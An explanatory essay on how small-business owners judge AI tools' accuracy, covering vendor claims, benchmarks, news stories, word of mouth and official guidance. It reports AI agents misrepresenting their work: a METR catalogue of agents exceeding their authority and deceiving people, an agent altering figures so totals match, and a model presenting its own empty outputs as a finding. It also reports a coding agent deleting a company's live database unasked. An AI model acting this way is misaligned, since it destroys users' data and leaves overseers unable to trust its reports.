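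The questions were deliberately hard, and a group of students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Owners know more than that about their own trade. Ordinary chatbots are also not always wrong, but a model that is wrong 10% of the time is much harder to detect than one that is always wrong, so the result is more likely to understate an owner's difficulty on unfamiliar subjects than to exaggerate it. Participants started with a high level of trust, relying heavily on the chatbots in the early conversations, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors. An owner who sees no such evidence therefore has no reason to rely on the chatbot less.

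Owners discover some of a language model's errors only after a delay. A wrong delivery date produces a complaint within days, but an owner may not notice a wrong tax treatment until a year later, when she no longer remembers where the advice came from and blames the accountant, the software or herself. Owners never discover other errors, because a customer who gets a confusing reply may buy elsewhere without complaining.

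An owner who checks only suspicious answers can instead come to trust the model too little, unless she remembers that she picked the ones that looked worst. In the earlier example, Ben checked the 20 drafts he doubted and found nine bad ones. If he judged the model by those 20 alone, he would think it was right 55% of the time, although it was right on 90 of the 100.

### Errors too rare to meet

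Even an owner who notices every error may not have seen one yet. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that 30 uses in a row are all correct is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. If 100 owners each use the same model 30 times for the same kind of job, about 55 of them will see no errors, 33 will see one, and 12 will see two or more. Those 12 will have good reason to think the model is wrong at least 7% of the time, while most of the others will think it is never wrong, even though all 100 are describing their experience honestly. Thirty is also only a quarter of the error-free uses in a row that the owner would need before she could safely stop checking emails.

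Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, studied how people treat risks they have learned about from experience. They had students choose between gambles, such as a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% risk of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Of those who had to learn the odds by trying each option as often as they liked, only 28% did. Each group had about 25 people, but the other gambles showed the same pattern, and people who learned from experience behaved as if rare events were less likely than they were.

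Much of the reason is that people stopped early, typically after trying the options about 15 times in all. If they tried the risky option half the time, a little under half of them would never have seen the large loss.

An owner deciding whether to check a model's output faces a similar gamble, between the small but certain effort of checking and the unlikely but large loss from an uncaught error. An owner who has read that a tool is wrong once in fifty answers may keep checking, while one who has had 30 good answers may stop, even if both use the same tool. The comparison isn't exact, because the students risked small sums on abstract gambles and could see every outcome.

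The same person can easily discount rare errors and overreact to visible ones. Before her first bad experience, a business owner gives the risk of error too little weight. After it, she may give that risk too much weight, particularly if the model made a mistake no person would make. Her estimate of the model's accuracy then goes from too high to too low, although the model has not changed.

### Beliefs about last year's model

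The formula assumes that the model's accuracy stays the same. When a vendor replaces the model, an owner's long experience with the old one may not apply to the new one.

Suppose an owner has used a chatbot 200 times and it has been right 160 times. She estimates its accuracy at 80%, and her past experience has a weight, S, of 200 uses. The vendor then brings in a new model that is right 96% of the time. After 50 more uses, 48 of them correct, the formula gives an estimate of (160 + 48) / 250, or about 83%. If she had started with the same 80% estimate but an S of only 10, her new estimate would be about 93%. Her experience with the old model has made her slower to recognize the improvement.

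An owner who gives more weight to recent answers does better when the model changes. If each answer counts 5% less with every new one that arrives, she is in effect judging by the last 20 or so. She will notice a change within weeks, but her estimate will fluctuate more, and when errors are rare, the last 20 answers will often include none. Giving more weight to recent answers helps only if the model changes often enough to justify the noisier estimate.

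Owners who have stopped using AI have the most outdated beliefs. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after catching one inventing a supplier has seen no new evidence since. Models have become considerably more accurate, so that person is probably too pessimistic. Owners can also be too optimistic. If a vendor moves a product to a cheaper model that handles long documents badly, an owner who trusted the old model may go on trusting the product for months, especially if she notices few of the new errors.

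It is uncertain how much belief people transfer between versions. Biswas and colleagues measured a carry-over of 3 to 4 points in every 10, but that was between different tasks with the same assistant. The carry-over could well be larger when the task and the product name stay the same, because the old experience then looks entirely relevant.

### Agents that report their own work

An owner who uses a chatbot sees its answer, but an agent that works through 40 invoices may show her only a message that it has finished. If it skipped three of them, or changed a figure to make the totals match, she still thinks the task succeeded. The share of errors she notices, a term in the formula for seen accuracy, falls towards zero, and the tool looks nearly perfect however many errors it makes.

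Agents sometimes misrepresent what they have done. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and deceived people about it. The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because it leaves out jobs that went well and deceptions that nobody found.

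An owner may learn from experience that when her agent reports a task "finished", the work is done, but that experience is evidence only about that agent. If she or her software supplier switches to a cheaper one, its reports of "finished" may be less reliable and still look the same.

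## What vendors claim about accuracy

An owner usually reads a vendor's description of a tool before she sees any of its answers, so the vendor's claim often becomes her starting estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a vendor advertises 98% accuracy and the tool is right 75% of the time on her work. If she gives the claim as much weight as 100 answers she has checked herself, her estimate after 20 uses will still be 94%, even if she notices every error. If she gives it as much weight as ten answers, her estimate will be 83%.

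### A percentage measured on something else

Workado, an Arizona company, sold an "AI Content Detector" that sorted text into human-written and AI-written. It advertised 98.3% accuracy, mainly to people who write marketing copy and other plain text, and for about a year it offered unlimited use for $49 a month. Although the detector classified text instead of writing it, its users had to decide how far to trust it, as they would with a chatbot.

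The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, traced the source of Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure. According to its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the AI-text detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it to tell real research abstracts from ChatGPT's imitations, and it scored 98.3% on academic text. Workado never tested it on marketing copy. The students had tested it on non-academic text and published the results. Their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the detector recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

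A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, missing AI-written texts and wrongly flagging human-written ones. If half the texts in the students' test were AI-written and both figures come from the same run, the detector must have cleared about 96% of the human-written ones. If a magazine editor ran 100 freelance articles through it, 20 of them written by AI, it would flag about 11 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 3 of the other 80. About 11 of the 14 flags would be correct, and about 9 of the 86 articles that passed would be AI-written.

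The FTC also simplified its account of the detector's accuracy. In its press release, it gave the accuracy on general-purpose text as 53%, and its head of consumer protection said the product "did no better than a coin toss", which would have flagged 40 of the 80 human writers on average.

The editor wouldn't have learned any of this by using the detector. Hardly anyone tells her afterwards who wrote an article, so she notices almost none of the detector's errors, and the advertised figure remains her main evidence.

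### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' condition and treatment. It advertised rates for hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it claimed a "critical" rate below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

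A rate that low is very hard to establish. By the rule that called for 120 error-free emails, the company would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years' work for one person. Pieces had generated over 5.4 million summaries, so the obstacle was the time needed to read them. Whoever defines "critical" and "severe" also decides which errors count.

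The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated Pieces' accuracy figures and found them "likely inaccurate". In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly. It paid no money, according to a law firm's summary, Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces said the attorney general's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. "Likely inaccurate" is a much weaker finding than a measured error rate. But at least four major Texas hospitals had bought the software, and they had far more means to test it than a small firm would.

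### "Hallucination-free"

Some vendors of legal research tools went further and promised no hallucinations, at least in their citations. Their tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A Thomson Reuters executive said this method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims at Stanford. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, put them to three such tools and to GPT-4, and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly cited a source as support. Answers that failed to address the question, or gave facts without a citation, counted as incomplete. The paper's overall figures imply roughly this breakdown:

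| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | Under 23% | 17% | Over 60% | Over 42% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool, but mostly because it gave so few complete answers. A vendor could therefore advertise a low hallucination rate for a tool that rarely gives complete answers. Users had good reason to check any complete answer they got from either tool.

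"Hallucination-free citations" may also be true in the narrow sense that every cited case exists, even if the tool cites a real case for something the case doesn't support. Lexis+ AI, for instance, gave an abortion-law standard from a case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's own summary of the research, criticized vendors for not precisely defining "hallucination". Searching a database doesn't prevent such errors, because the search can return a passage that resembles the question but comes from the wrong state or decade.

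The vendors were right that retrieval helps, since all three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. The researchers designed the questions to find weaknesses, so the tools probably did better on routine ones. They tested 2024 products, and *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, a review of the study on the law librarians' site LLRX, points out that both companies have since released newer ones.

An October 2025 test by the evaluation company Vals AI had more favourable results. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT each got 79% to 81% of 210 research questions right, while lawyers working without AI got 71%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist tools but cited weaker sources. An owner choosing between a chatbot and a solicitor should care more about the comparison with lawyers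 than about whether the chatbot is free of errors. However, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose claims the Stanford team had tested, did not take part. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* describes the company's newer product as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which nobody could check by counting errors.

### A high place in the rankings

Vendors of general-purpose models more often advertise benchmark results. A high rank is some evidence of a model's quality, but it poorly predicts how two leading models will compare on a particular firm's work.

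The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The totals were close, but Astra had set a record in mathematics and Fable was ahead in software. The ranking is of little help to a shop owner who needs neither.

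Epoch then tried the models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the output against the standard expected of an Epoch employee, and both Astra and Fable met 65% of the criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer versions of the two models were roughly level on the index, but Fable led by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. One odd task can't easily explain that gap, because a single task in a set of 11 can move the average by nine points at most.

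Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, often compare AI with earlier AI instead of with people, and sometimes find that developers have trained a model to do well on the test. Real work also requires judgement about what matters. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

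A score on real work can mislead an owner who reads it as the chance that an answer is right. The work met 65% of the criteria, but Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every job, so the chance of getting a job good enough to use unchecked was close to zero, although the drafts could still save time. By contrast, Epoch tried a basic chart-making task with Fable 5.1 and found that the model usually got it right the first time, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates that job.

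The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks. The benchmark covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately leaves out others, including real estate. An estate agent who chose the top model from either this benchmark or Epoch's would have equally little evidence of how well it handles property listings.

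Some benchmarks are themselves flawed. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight in October, verified one, judged three flawed and had too little information about four.

Scores also go out of date quickly, and an old one can make a tool look worse than it is. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to a professional standard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in mid-2026. By November, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

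### Demonstrations, happy customers and hours saved

In a demonstration, the vendor picks the example and can rehearse it. In Ahuja's tests, 57 combinations of model, task and set-up got one case entirely right, and so could have impressed a buyer. At least 25 of those 57 (44%) fell short of the stricter standard.

Customer stories are also weak evidence, even when true, because vendors choose which ones to publish. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, a customer has about a 4% chance of getting 30 right answers in a row. A vendor with 10,000 customers who had each used the tool 30 times could expect more than 400 of them to have never had a wrong answer, and the vendor needs only three or four for its website. A story would be better evidence if the vendor had chosen the customer at random.

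Claims about time need a different kind of scrutiny, because the time saved may be the model's running time rather than the owner's working time. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model it has since replaced, OpenAI reported that Astra took about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75. An owner who serves customers while the agent works may hardly notice the difference.

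A business owner needs to know how much time an agent saves her after she checks its work and redoes its failures. Suppose a job takes her 30 minutes by hand, checking the agent's version takes 8, and she has to redo the 27% of jobs that the agent fails. On average she spends 8 minutes per job checking and about 8 redoing failures, so she saves about 14 minutes. A vendor that left out her checking time could advertise a saving of about 22 minutes.

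The boldest time-saving claim is that the tool replaces an employee. Air AI sold small businesses a "conversational AI" for phone calls, along with coaching and licences to resell its services. According to a summary of the FTC's complaint by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the company claimed that the product could work on its own and let buyers avoid hiring. The FTC also alleged that Air AI made false promises about earnings and refunds, and CFO Dive put customers' losses at roughly $19 million. The settlement, which the FTC announced in March 2026, banned Air AI from marketing business opportunities. The agency reported no test of how many calls the software handled properly, so the case is better evidence about false promises of income than about accuracy.

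### How far marketing moves an owner

The money paid to Air AI shows that claims can persuade some owners to buy, but not how persuasive those claims are, because the complaint leaves out people who saw the same advertisements and ignored them. The buyers may also have cared more about the promised refund than about the software.

Experiments can separate the effect of a description from the effect of the product. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, presenting an AI as "Morgan" or as a "black box" was enough to change how much work people gave it. But the two presentations differed in how human the AI seemed, and the participants were not choosing software for a firm. The forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues came closer to advertising, because participants were told that the model was sophisticated. Since all of them were told this, the studies can't show how much it raised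 their confidence.

The Federal Reserve Banks found that firms planning to use AI name accuracy as a challenge much less often than firms already using it. This is what one would expect if marketing reached owners before errors did, but planners may simply have had more pressing concerns, such as choosing a tool. A trial could test whether accuracy claims affect owners' expectations by showing them all a description of a tool, including an accuracy figure for only half of them, then asking how often they expect the tool to be right. Researchers could ask again after ten answers to learn how long the figure's effect lasts.

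### When a vendor deserves belief

Vendors can test on a much larger scale than their customers can. An owner would struggle to check 120 emails, while a vendor can test 10,000 cases and repeat the test with every update. Some vendors also publish unflattering results. On the launch page for its new model, OpenAI reported a result of 72.6% on a test of everyday computer work, well short of a perfect score.

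Vendors also face legal risk for unsupported accuracy claims. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) requires Workado to have sound evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to describe that evidence on the product's web pages. The FTC made the order final in August 2025, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. Such enforcement helps honest vendors, because an owner who compares one company's invented 98% accuracy with another's carefully measured 90% will buy the wrong product.

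The argument from knowledge fails, however, when the vendor has only put its name on someone else's model. Workado knew less about its detector than the students who built it, and a small firm's bookkeeping or customer-service tool may also run on a model that its vendor did not make. The argument from liability looks weak in the cases above. Pieces paid nothing, and Air AI agreed to a court order that suspended all but $50,000 of an $18 million judgment because the company and its operators couldn't pay. The $50,000 comes to about a quarter of a cent for each dollar that customers lost.

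These points suggest giving more weight to a claim when it is specific enough to disprove. "98.3% accurate" was false for marketing copy, but the FTC could trace the number to a test and compare it with other results. If Workado had written "98.3% accurate on research abstracts", a marketer could have seen immediately that the test had nothing to do with her work.

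## News stories and word of mouth

Most owners have heard a few stories about AI failing badly for someone else and a few about it working very well. The press mostly reports failures, and other owners mostly talk about what worked, so news stories tend to lower trust in the tools and word of mouth tends to raise it. Neither source usually mentions how many people used the same tool and had nothing to report.

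### How a story becomes an estimate

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, they played people a list of names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other, then asked whether the list had more men or women. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

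Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind works well enough when common things are also the memorable ones. But a chatbot makes the news when it invents a court case, not when it drafts an ordinary letter correctly.

A good memory wouldn't solve the problem, because an error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and news stories rarely include the second number. Suppose journalists report one in every 10,000 of a tool's errors. Over a few years its use grows tenfold and its error rate halves:

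| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Errors per year | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| News stories per year | 4 | 20 |

A reader can see five times as many failures from a tool that has become twice as reliable, if people use it ten times as much. Lists of failures can mislead in the same way, and they can only get longer. *AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023), a running list on the technology site Tech.co, was still growing in October 2026. Its summary describes AI errors as "very common", but a long list is compatible with almost any error rate.

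The updating formula from the section on repeated use shows how an owner goes wrong if she treats news stories about failures as her own experience. If she starts with an 80% reliability estimate and a prior worth ten answers, one failure lowers her estimate to 73%, and ten lower it to 40%. But the ten stories came from millions of uses, and she hasn't counted any of the successes. Over a million uses, a tool that errs once in ten answers and a tool that errs once in 10,000 will both produce failures, so hearing about one failure barely helps her tell which kind she has.

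### A wrong refund policy

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not allow claims after travel, as the page linked in the chatbot's answer explained. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

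People often cite the Air Canada chatbot case as a language model's mistake, but the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. It may have been an older kind that returns sentences written by staff, in which case a person made the error. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

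The decision is better evidence about who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, and the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but an owner with a chatbot on her site has good reason to expect similar treatment.

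She can also take C, the cost of a wrong answer, from the case. If a right answer saves $2 of staff time and a wrong one costs $812, the chatbot needs to be right about 99.75% of the time to break even. However, few customers take a wrong answer to a tribunal. If one in a hundred did and the other errors cost nothing, the average cost would be about $8 and the threshold would drop to about 80%. News stories usually report unusually bad outcomes, so an owner who treats the reported cost as the average will be too cautious.

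### Court cases that never existed

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the fake cases.

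The model invented the cases, and the lawyers did not look them up. An owner can reasonably conclude that a language model may invent a source and then invent more evidence for it, so asking the same chatbot to confirm its source is a poor check.

She can't infer how often this happens from the size of the database, although its growth makes striking headlines. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill, a legal software company, put it at 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. The total tripled in less than ten months, but new entries averaged about five a day both before and after mid-May. These dates reflect when Charlotin added cases, which may be well after the lawyers filed them.

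Charlotin's database includes only cases where a court addressed the problem, so it also misses every invented citation that nobody caught. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate how often those filings contain invented citations.

Researchers can test models directly to measure how often they invent citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented citations was no longer falling consistently, and GPT-5.1 invented significantly more than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, but the result supports a worry that the court cases alone could not support.

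Unlike the court database, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) accounts for the mistakes people made in references before chatbots existed. It compares the share of references that match no known work with the share before language models, and attributes only the excess to AI.

Rates can mislead too, especially when people repeat them. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The original method had extracted and classified the references badly, and after rereading the reference lists from their source files, the researchers corrected the figure to about 0.14%. Anyone who heard only the first figure would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 120.

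People can also repeat a correct figure without the conditions under which it was measured. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) mentioned in passing that legal research tools hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, citing the study by Magesh and colleagues. That study tested 2024 products with questions designed to find weaknesses, but a reader would reasonably take the figures as the normal error rate of today's tools.

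### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, founder Jer Crane wrote that the agent had run into a login problem and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Railway, the company hosting the data, did not ask for confirmation. Its system also deleted the backups, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and the deletion took nine seconds.

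The model did something destructive that nobody had asked for. The set-up made this much worse, because the backups disappeared with the original data and no step required a person's approval. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also points to the decision to give the agent access to the live system. An owner can conclude that an agent with permission to delete her records might delete them, and that a backup in the same place may not survive. The story has little bearing on a chatbot that drafts emails and can't delete anything.

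Details changed as the story spread. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) described Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", although Cursor is another company's product and only ran Anthropic's model. The Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote in one place that the agent had deleted the company's production code, and in another that it had deleted the database. Readers need these details to judge whether their own tools could do the same.

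Tom's Hardware reported in a follow-up that Railway recovered the data two days after Crane's first post, and then extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. An owner who saw only the first report would believe that PocketOS had permanently lost three months of bookings.

### Whom owners listen to

Reimagine Main Street's *AI Adoption Trends and Strategic Insights* (2025) covers 947 American small businesses, surveyed with support from PayPal and help from partner organisations. It asked owners how they usually learn about new technology of any kind:

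| Source | Firms using AI | Firms with no plans to | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own research | 79% | 54% | 64% |
| Friends and peers | 58% | 35% | 49% |
| Professional organisations and networks | 49% | 30% | 39% |
| Social media | 40% | 26% | 32% |
| Conferences | 38% | 25% | 31% |
| Direct marketing | 37% | 20% | 24% |

Twice as many owners hear about tools from peers as from vendors. AI users named every source more often than owners with no plans to use AI, so the figures can't show that peers in particular persuade people. Owners who are curious about technology probably talk about it more and adopt it sooner. Owners' "own research" may also be mostly reading and watching what other people say.

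*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. The researchers used language models to sort the posts and checked the results against a sample that people had labelled. About 31% of the posts expressed trust, 26% distrust and 41% neither. Personal experience was by far the most common reason posters gave for both trust and distrust, and they rarely cited friends, colleagues or social media.

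Word of mouth may matter more than this suggests, because people don't always know what shaped their views. A news story can make someone notice errors that they then count as personal experience. The posts also came from forums about AI, where regular users gather, and a post about personal experience is itself word of mouth for everyone who reads it.

### Why wins travel further among peers

An owner whose chatbot saves her an hour a day can talk about it for months, but one who gave up after two weeks has usually forgotten about it by the next trade dinner, and may not want to admit she wasted money on a subscription.

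Suppose 100 owners try a tool for writing quotes, and it works for 40 of them. If half of those 40 mention it to others but only a tenth of the remaining 60 do, their friends hear 20 good reports and six bad ones. About 77% of the reports are good, although the tool worked for 40% of the owners. Vendors choose which customer stories to publish, but word of mouth can be skewed like this without anyone selecting the reports.

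People who make online videos have another reason to prefer success stories, since "how I doubled my bookings" attracts more viewers than "it was all right", and a vendor may be paying for the video. An accountant may earn a commission on the software she recommends, but she also sees the books of dozens of firms, including mistakes their owners never noticed, so she may know how many clients use a tool and how many had to correct its work. A trade group could learn this by asking all its members instead of inviting the successful ones to speak.

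Peers can also tell an owner how many times they have used a model, if she asks. A friend who only says "it's brilliant" gives her almost nothing to calculate with. If the friend used it for 30 quotes and 27 were right, an owner who initially estimated that 80% of answers would be right, and gave that estimate the weight of ten answers, can raise it to 87.5%. She should raise it less if her friend's quotes are simpler than hers, or if the friend wouldn't have noticed a wrong one.

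### When one failure counts against every AI

Stories about one system also affect beliefs about others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost much of her home care. Half read that an algorithm had miscalculated her hours, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, and the second group rated a person. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

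The gap was also about half a point in a sample matched to the US population and in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology. In a further study, Longoni and colleagues told all 502 participants that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong, so that both groups had the same base rate. The gap remained, at 5.4 against 4.8, and people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalised as much as everyone else. Participants thought algorithms were more alike than people are, and the gap disappeared when the researchers described the systems as having little in common.

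People in these studies generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. But everybody read about a failure, so the results do not show how much either story changed their minds.

Other experiments found similar effects. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, tested whether seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones, and according to Biswas and colleagues, it does. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about a chatbot or human assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. In the first study, with 720 people, the story made readers think worse of all assistants of that kind. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the AI's behaviour lowered opinions of AI in general, but the human's did not lower opinions of humans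 in general. Both studies measured moral judgements, so they are weaker evidence on whether owners expect more mistakes.

Some spillover makes sense because many products for small firms run on the same few models, and the earlier research on cognitive profiles found that different systems tend to share strengths and weaknesses. But a failure matters more to an owner if her own tool shares the part that failed. After the PocketOS story, an owner has reason to worry about any agent that can delete her data, whichever company made the model. A spam filter or a chatbot without access to her files shares neither the permissions nor the missing confirmation step.

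### What one story is good for

A single incident can prove that a kind of failure exists. Before *Mata v. Avianca*, a careful person might have checked whether a cited case supported the argument without thinking to check whether the case was real. They would not have learned to make the second check from an average accuracy figure, because a model that is right 95% of the time could be wrong in many different ways.

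When a precaution is cheap, a business owner hardly needs to know how often agents fail. Suppose that keeping a copy of her bookings somewhere the agent can't reach costs £10 a month, and losing them would cost £20,000. The copy is worth having if the monthly chance of losing them is more than one in 2,000. She can't tell from the PocketOS story whether her own risk is above that, but if her agent has access to the live database, she would need strong evidence to assume it is lower. The same story is a poor reason to spend £1,000 a month on someone to watch the agent, which would be worthwhile only if the monthly risk were above 5%.

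People pass on stories about failures that are strange, expensive or funny, so an owner who relies on them to decide what to check will look for invented court cases and deleted databases but may overlook ordinary mistakes.

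## Official guidance and warnings

Government agencies now publish AI guides for small firms and, unlike vendors, earn nothing from a sale. Their guides could report how often a tool gets ordinary work wrong, which news stories leave out, but none of the six compared here gives an error rate for any task.

### What the guides contain

The SBA, the US government's agency for small firms, lists seven kinds of use for AI and four kinds of risk. The Australian government's business website has a page called *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, and Australia's National AI Centre, a government body, wrote *Guidance for AI adoption* for organisations new to AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence for small business* covers security. In New Zealand, *Pick the right tool and set it up to suit your business*, on business.govt.nz, guides owners through a first trial. *Artificial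 intelligence in business*, on Northern Ireland's official business site, covers uses, then benefits, then concerns.

| Guide | Uses it suggests | Advice on testing a tool | When checking can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | Seven kinds, from job adverts to customer service | Try cheap or free tools to see if they add value | Never, for free tools |
| *Artificial intelligence (AI)* | A long list, from emails to sales forecasts | Try several products and compare their accuracy | Not stated; riskier uses need more oversight |
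| business.govt.nz | Four low-risk starter tasks | Compare time, quality and risk with the usual method | Each firm sets its own rules |
| National AI Centre | Few; mostly examples of risk | Ask the vendor for proof, test before use, then monitor | Automated monitoring may do for low-stakes uses |
| *Artificial intelligence in business* | Many, including design and marketing | None | Not stated |
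| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Hardly any | Know where and how to fact-check | Not stated |

The balance between uses and risks in official guidance mostly depends on the publisher's job. Agencies that promote business put uses first and cover them at length, while the cyber security agency writes almost entirely about risk. The most positive document is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI conversation guide for small business* (2025), which has four ready-made prompts, two sentences on risk in general and a tip about not entering sensitive data. Official guidance as a whole is therefore less negative than an owner might expect, and her impression of AI could depend on which page she opens.

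None of the lists separates tasks AI does well from tasks it can only attempt. The SBA suggests using it to write job postings and to find hidden costs in a project, and an owner could easily assume it is equally good at both. The SBA never mentions that AI can make things up. The Australian business page does, but it describes off-the-shelf tools as "reliable, because they've been tested by many users". Many users would soon notice if a program crashed, but they are much worse at noticing wrong answers, because each user misses some of the wrong answers they get and never sees the ones other users get.

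business.govt.nz has the most practical test. The owner picks a repetitive task with results that are easy to review, such as drafting a quote, and notes how the AI's version compares with her usual one. A single trial can't reveal an error rate, though, as Ahuja's tests showed. The same guide recommends an "AI use log" for higher-risk tasks, with the date, the reviewer and any issues. An owner who logged every use of one kind, including the uses without issues, would have an error rate for her own work.

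Most of the advice on checking is too general to act on. *How to use AI responsibly*, from the British lender Start Up Loans, recommends validating outputs and avoiding over-reliance but does not specify how much checking is enough. The National AI Centre recommends human review for high-stakes decisions and accepts automated monitoring for low-stakes uses. This accounts for how serious an error would be but not how likely it is. A firm that followed this advice would check a contract clause equally closely whether its tool gets one in five wrong or one in 5,000.

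### Why a warning on every answer can't find the bad ones

A warning should make a reader more doubtful of an answer only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of a wrong answer after the warning = odds before × (share of wrong answers with the warning / share of right answers with the warning)

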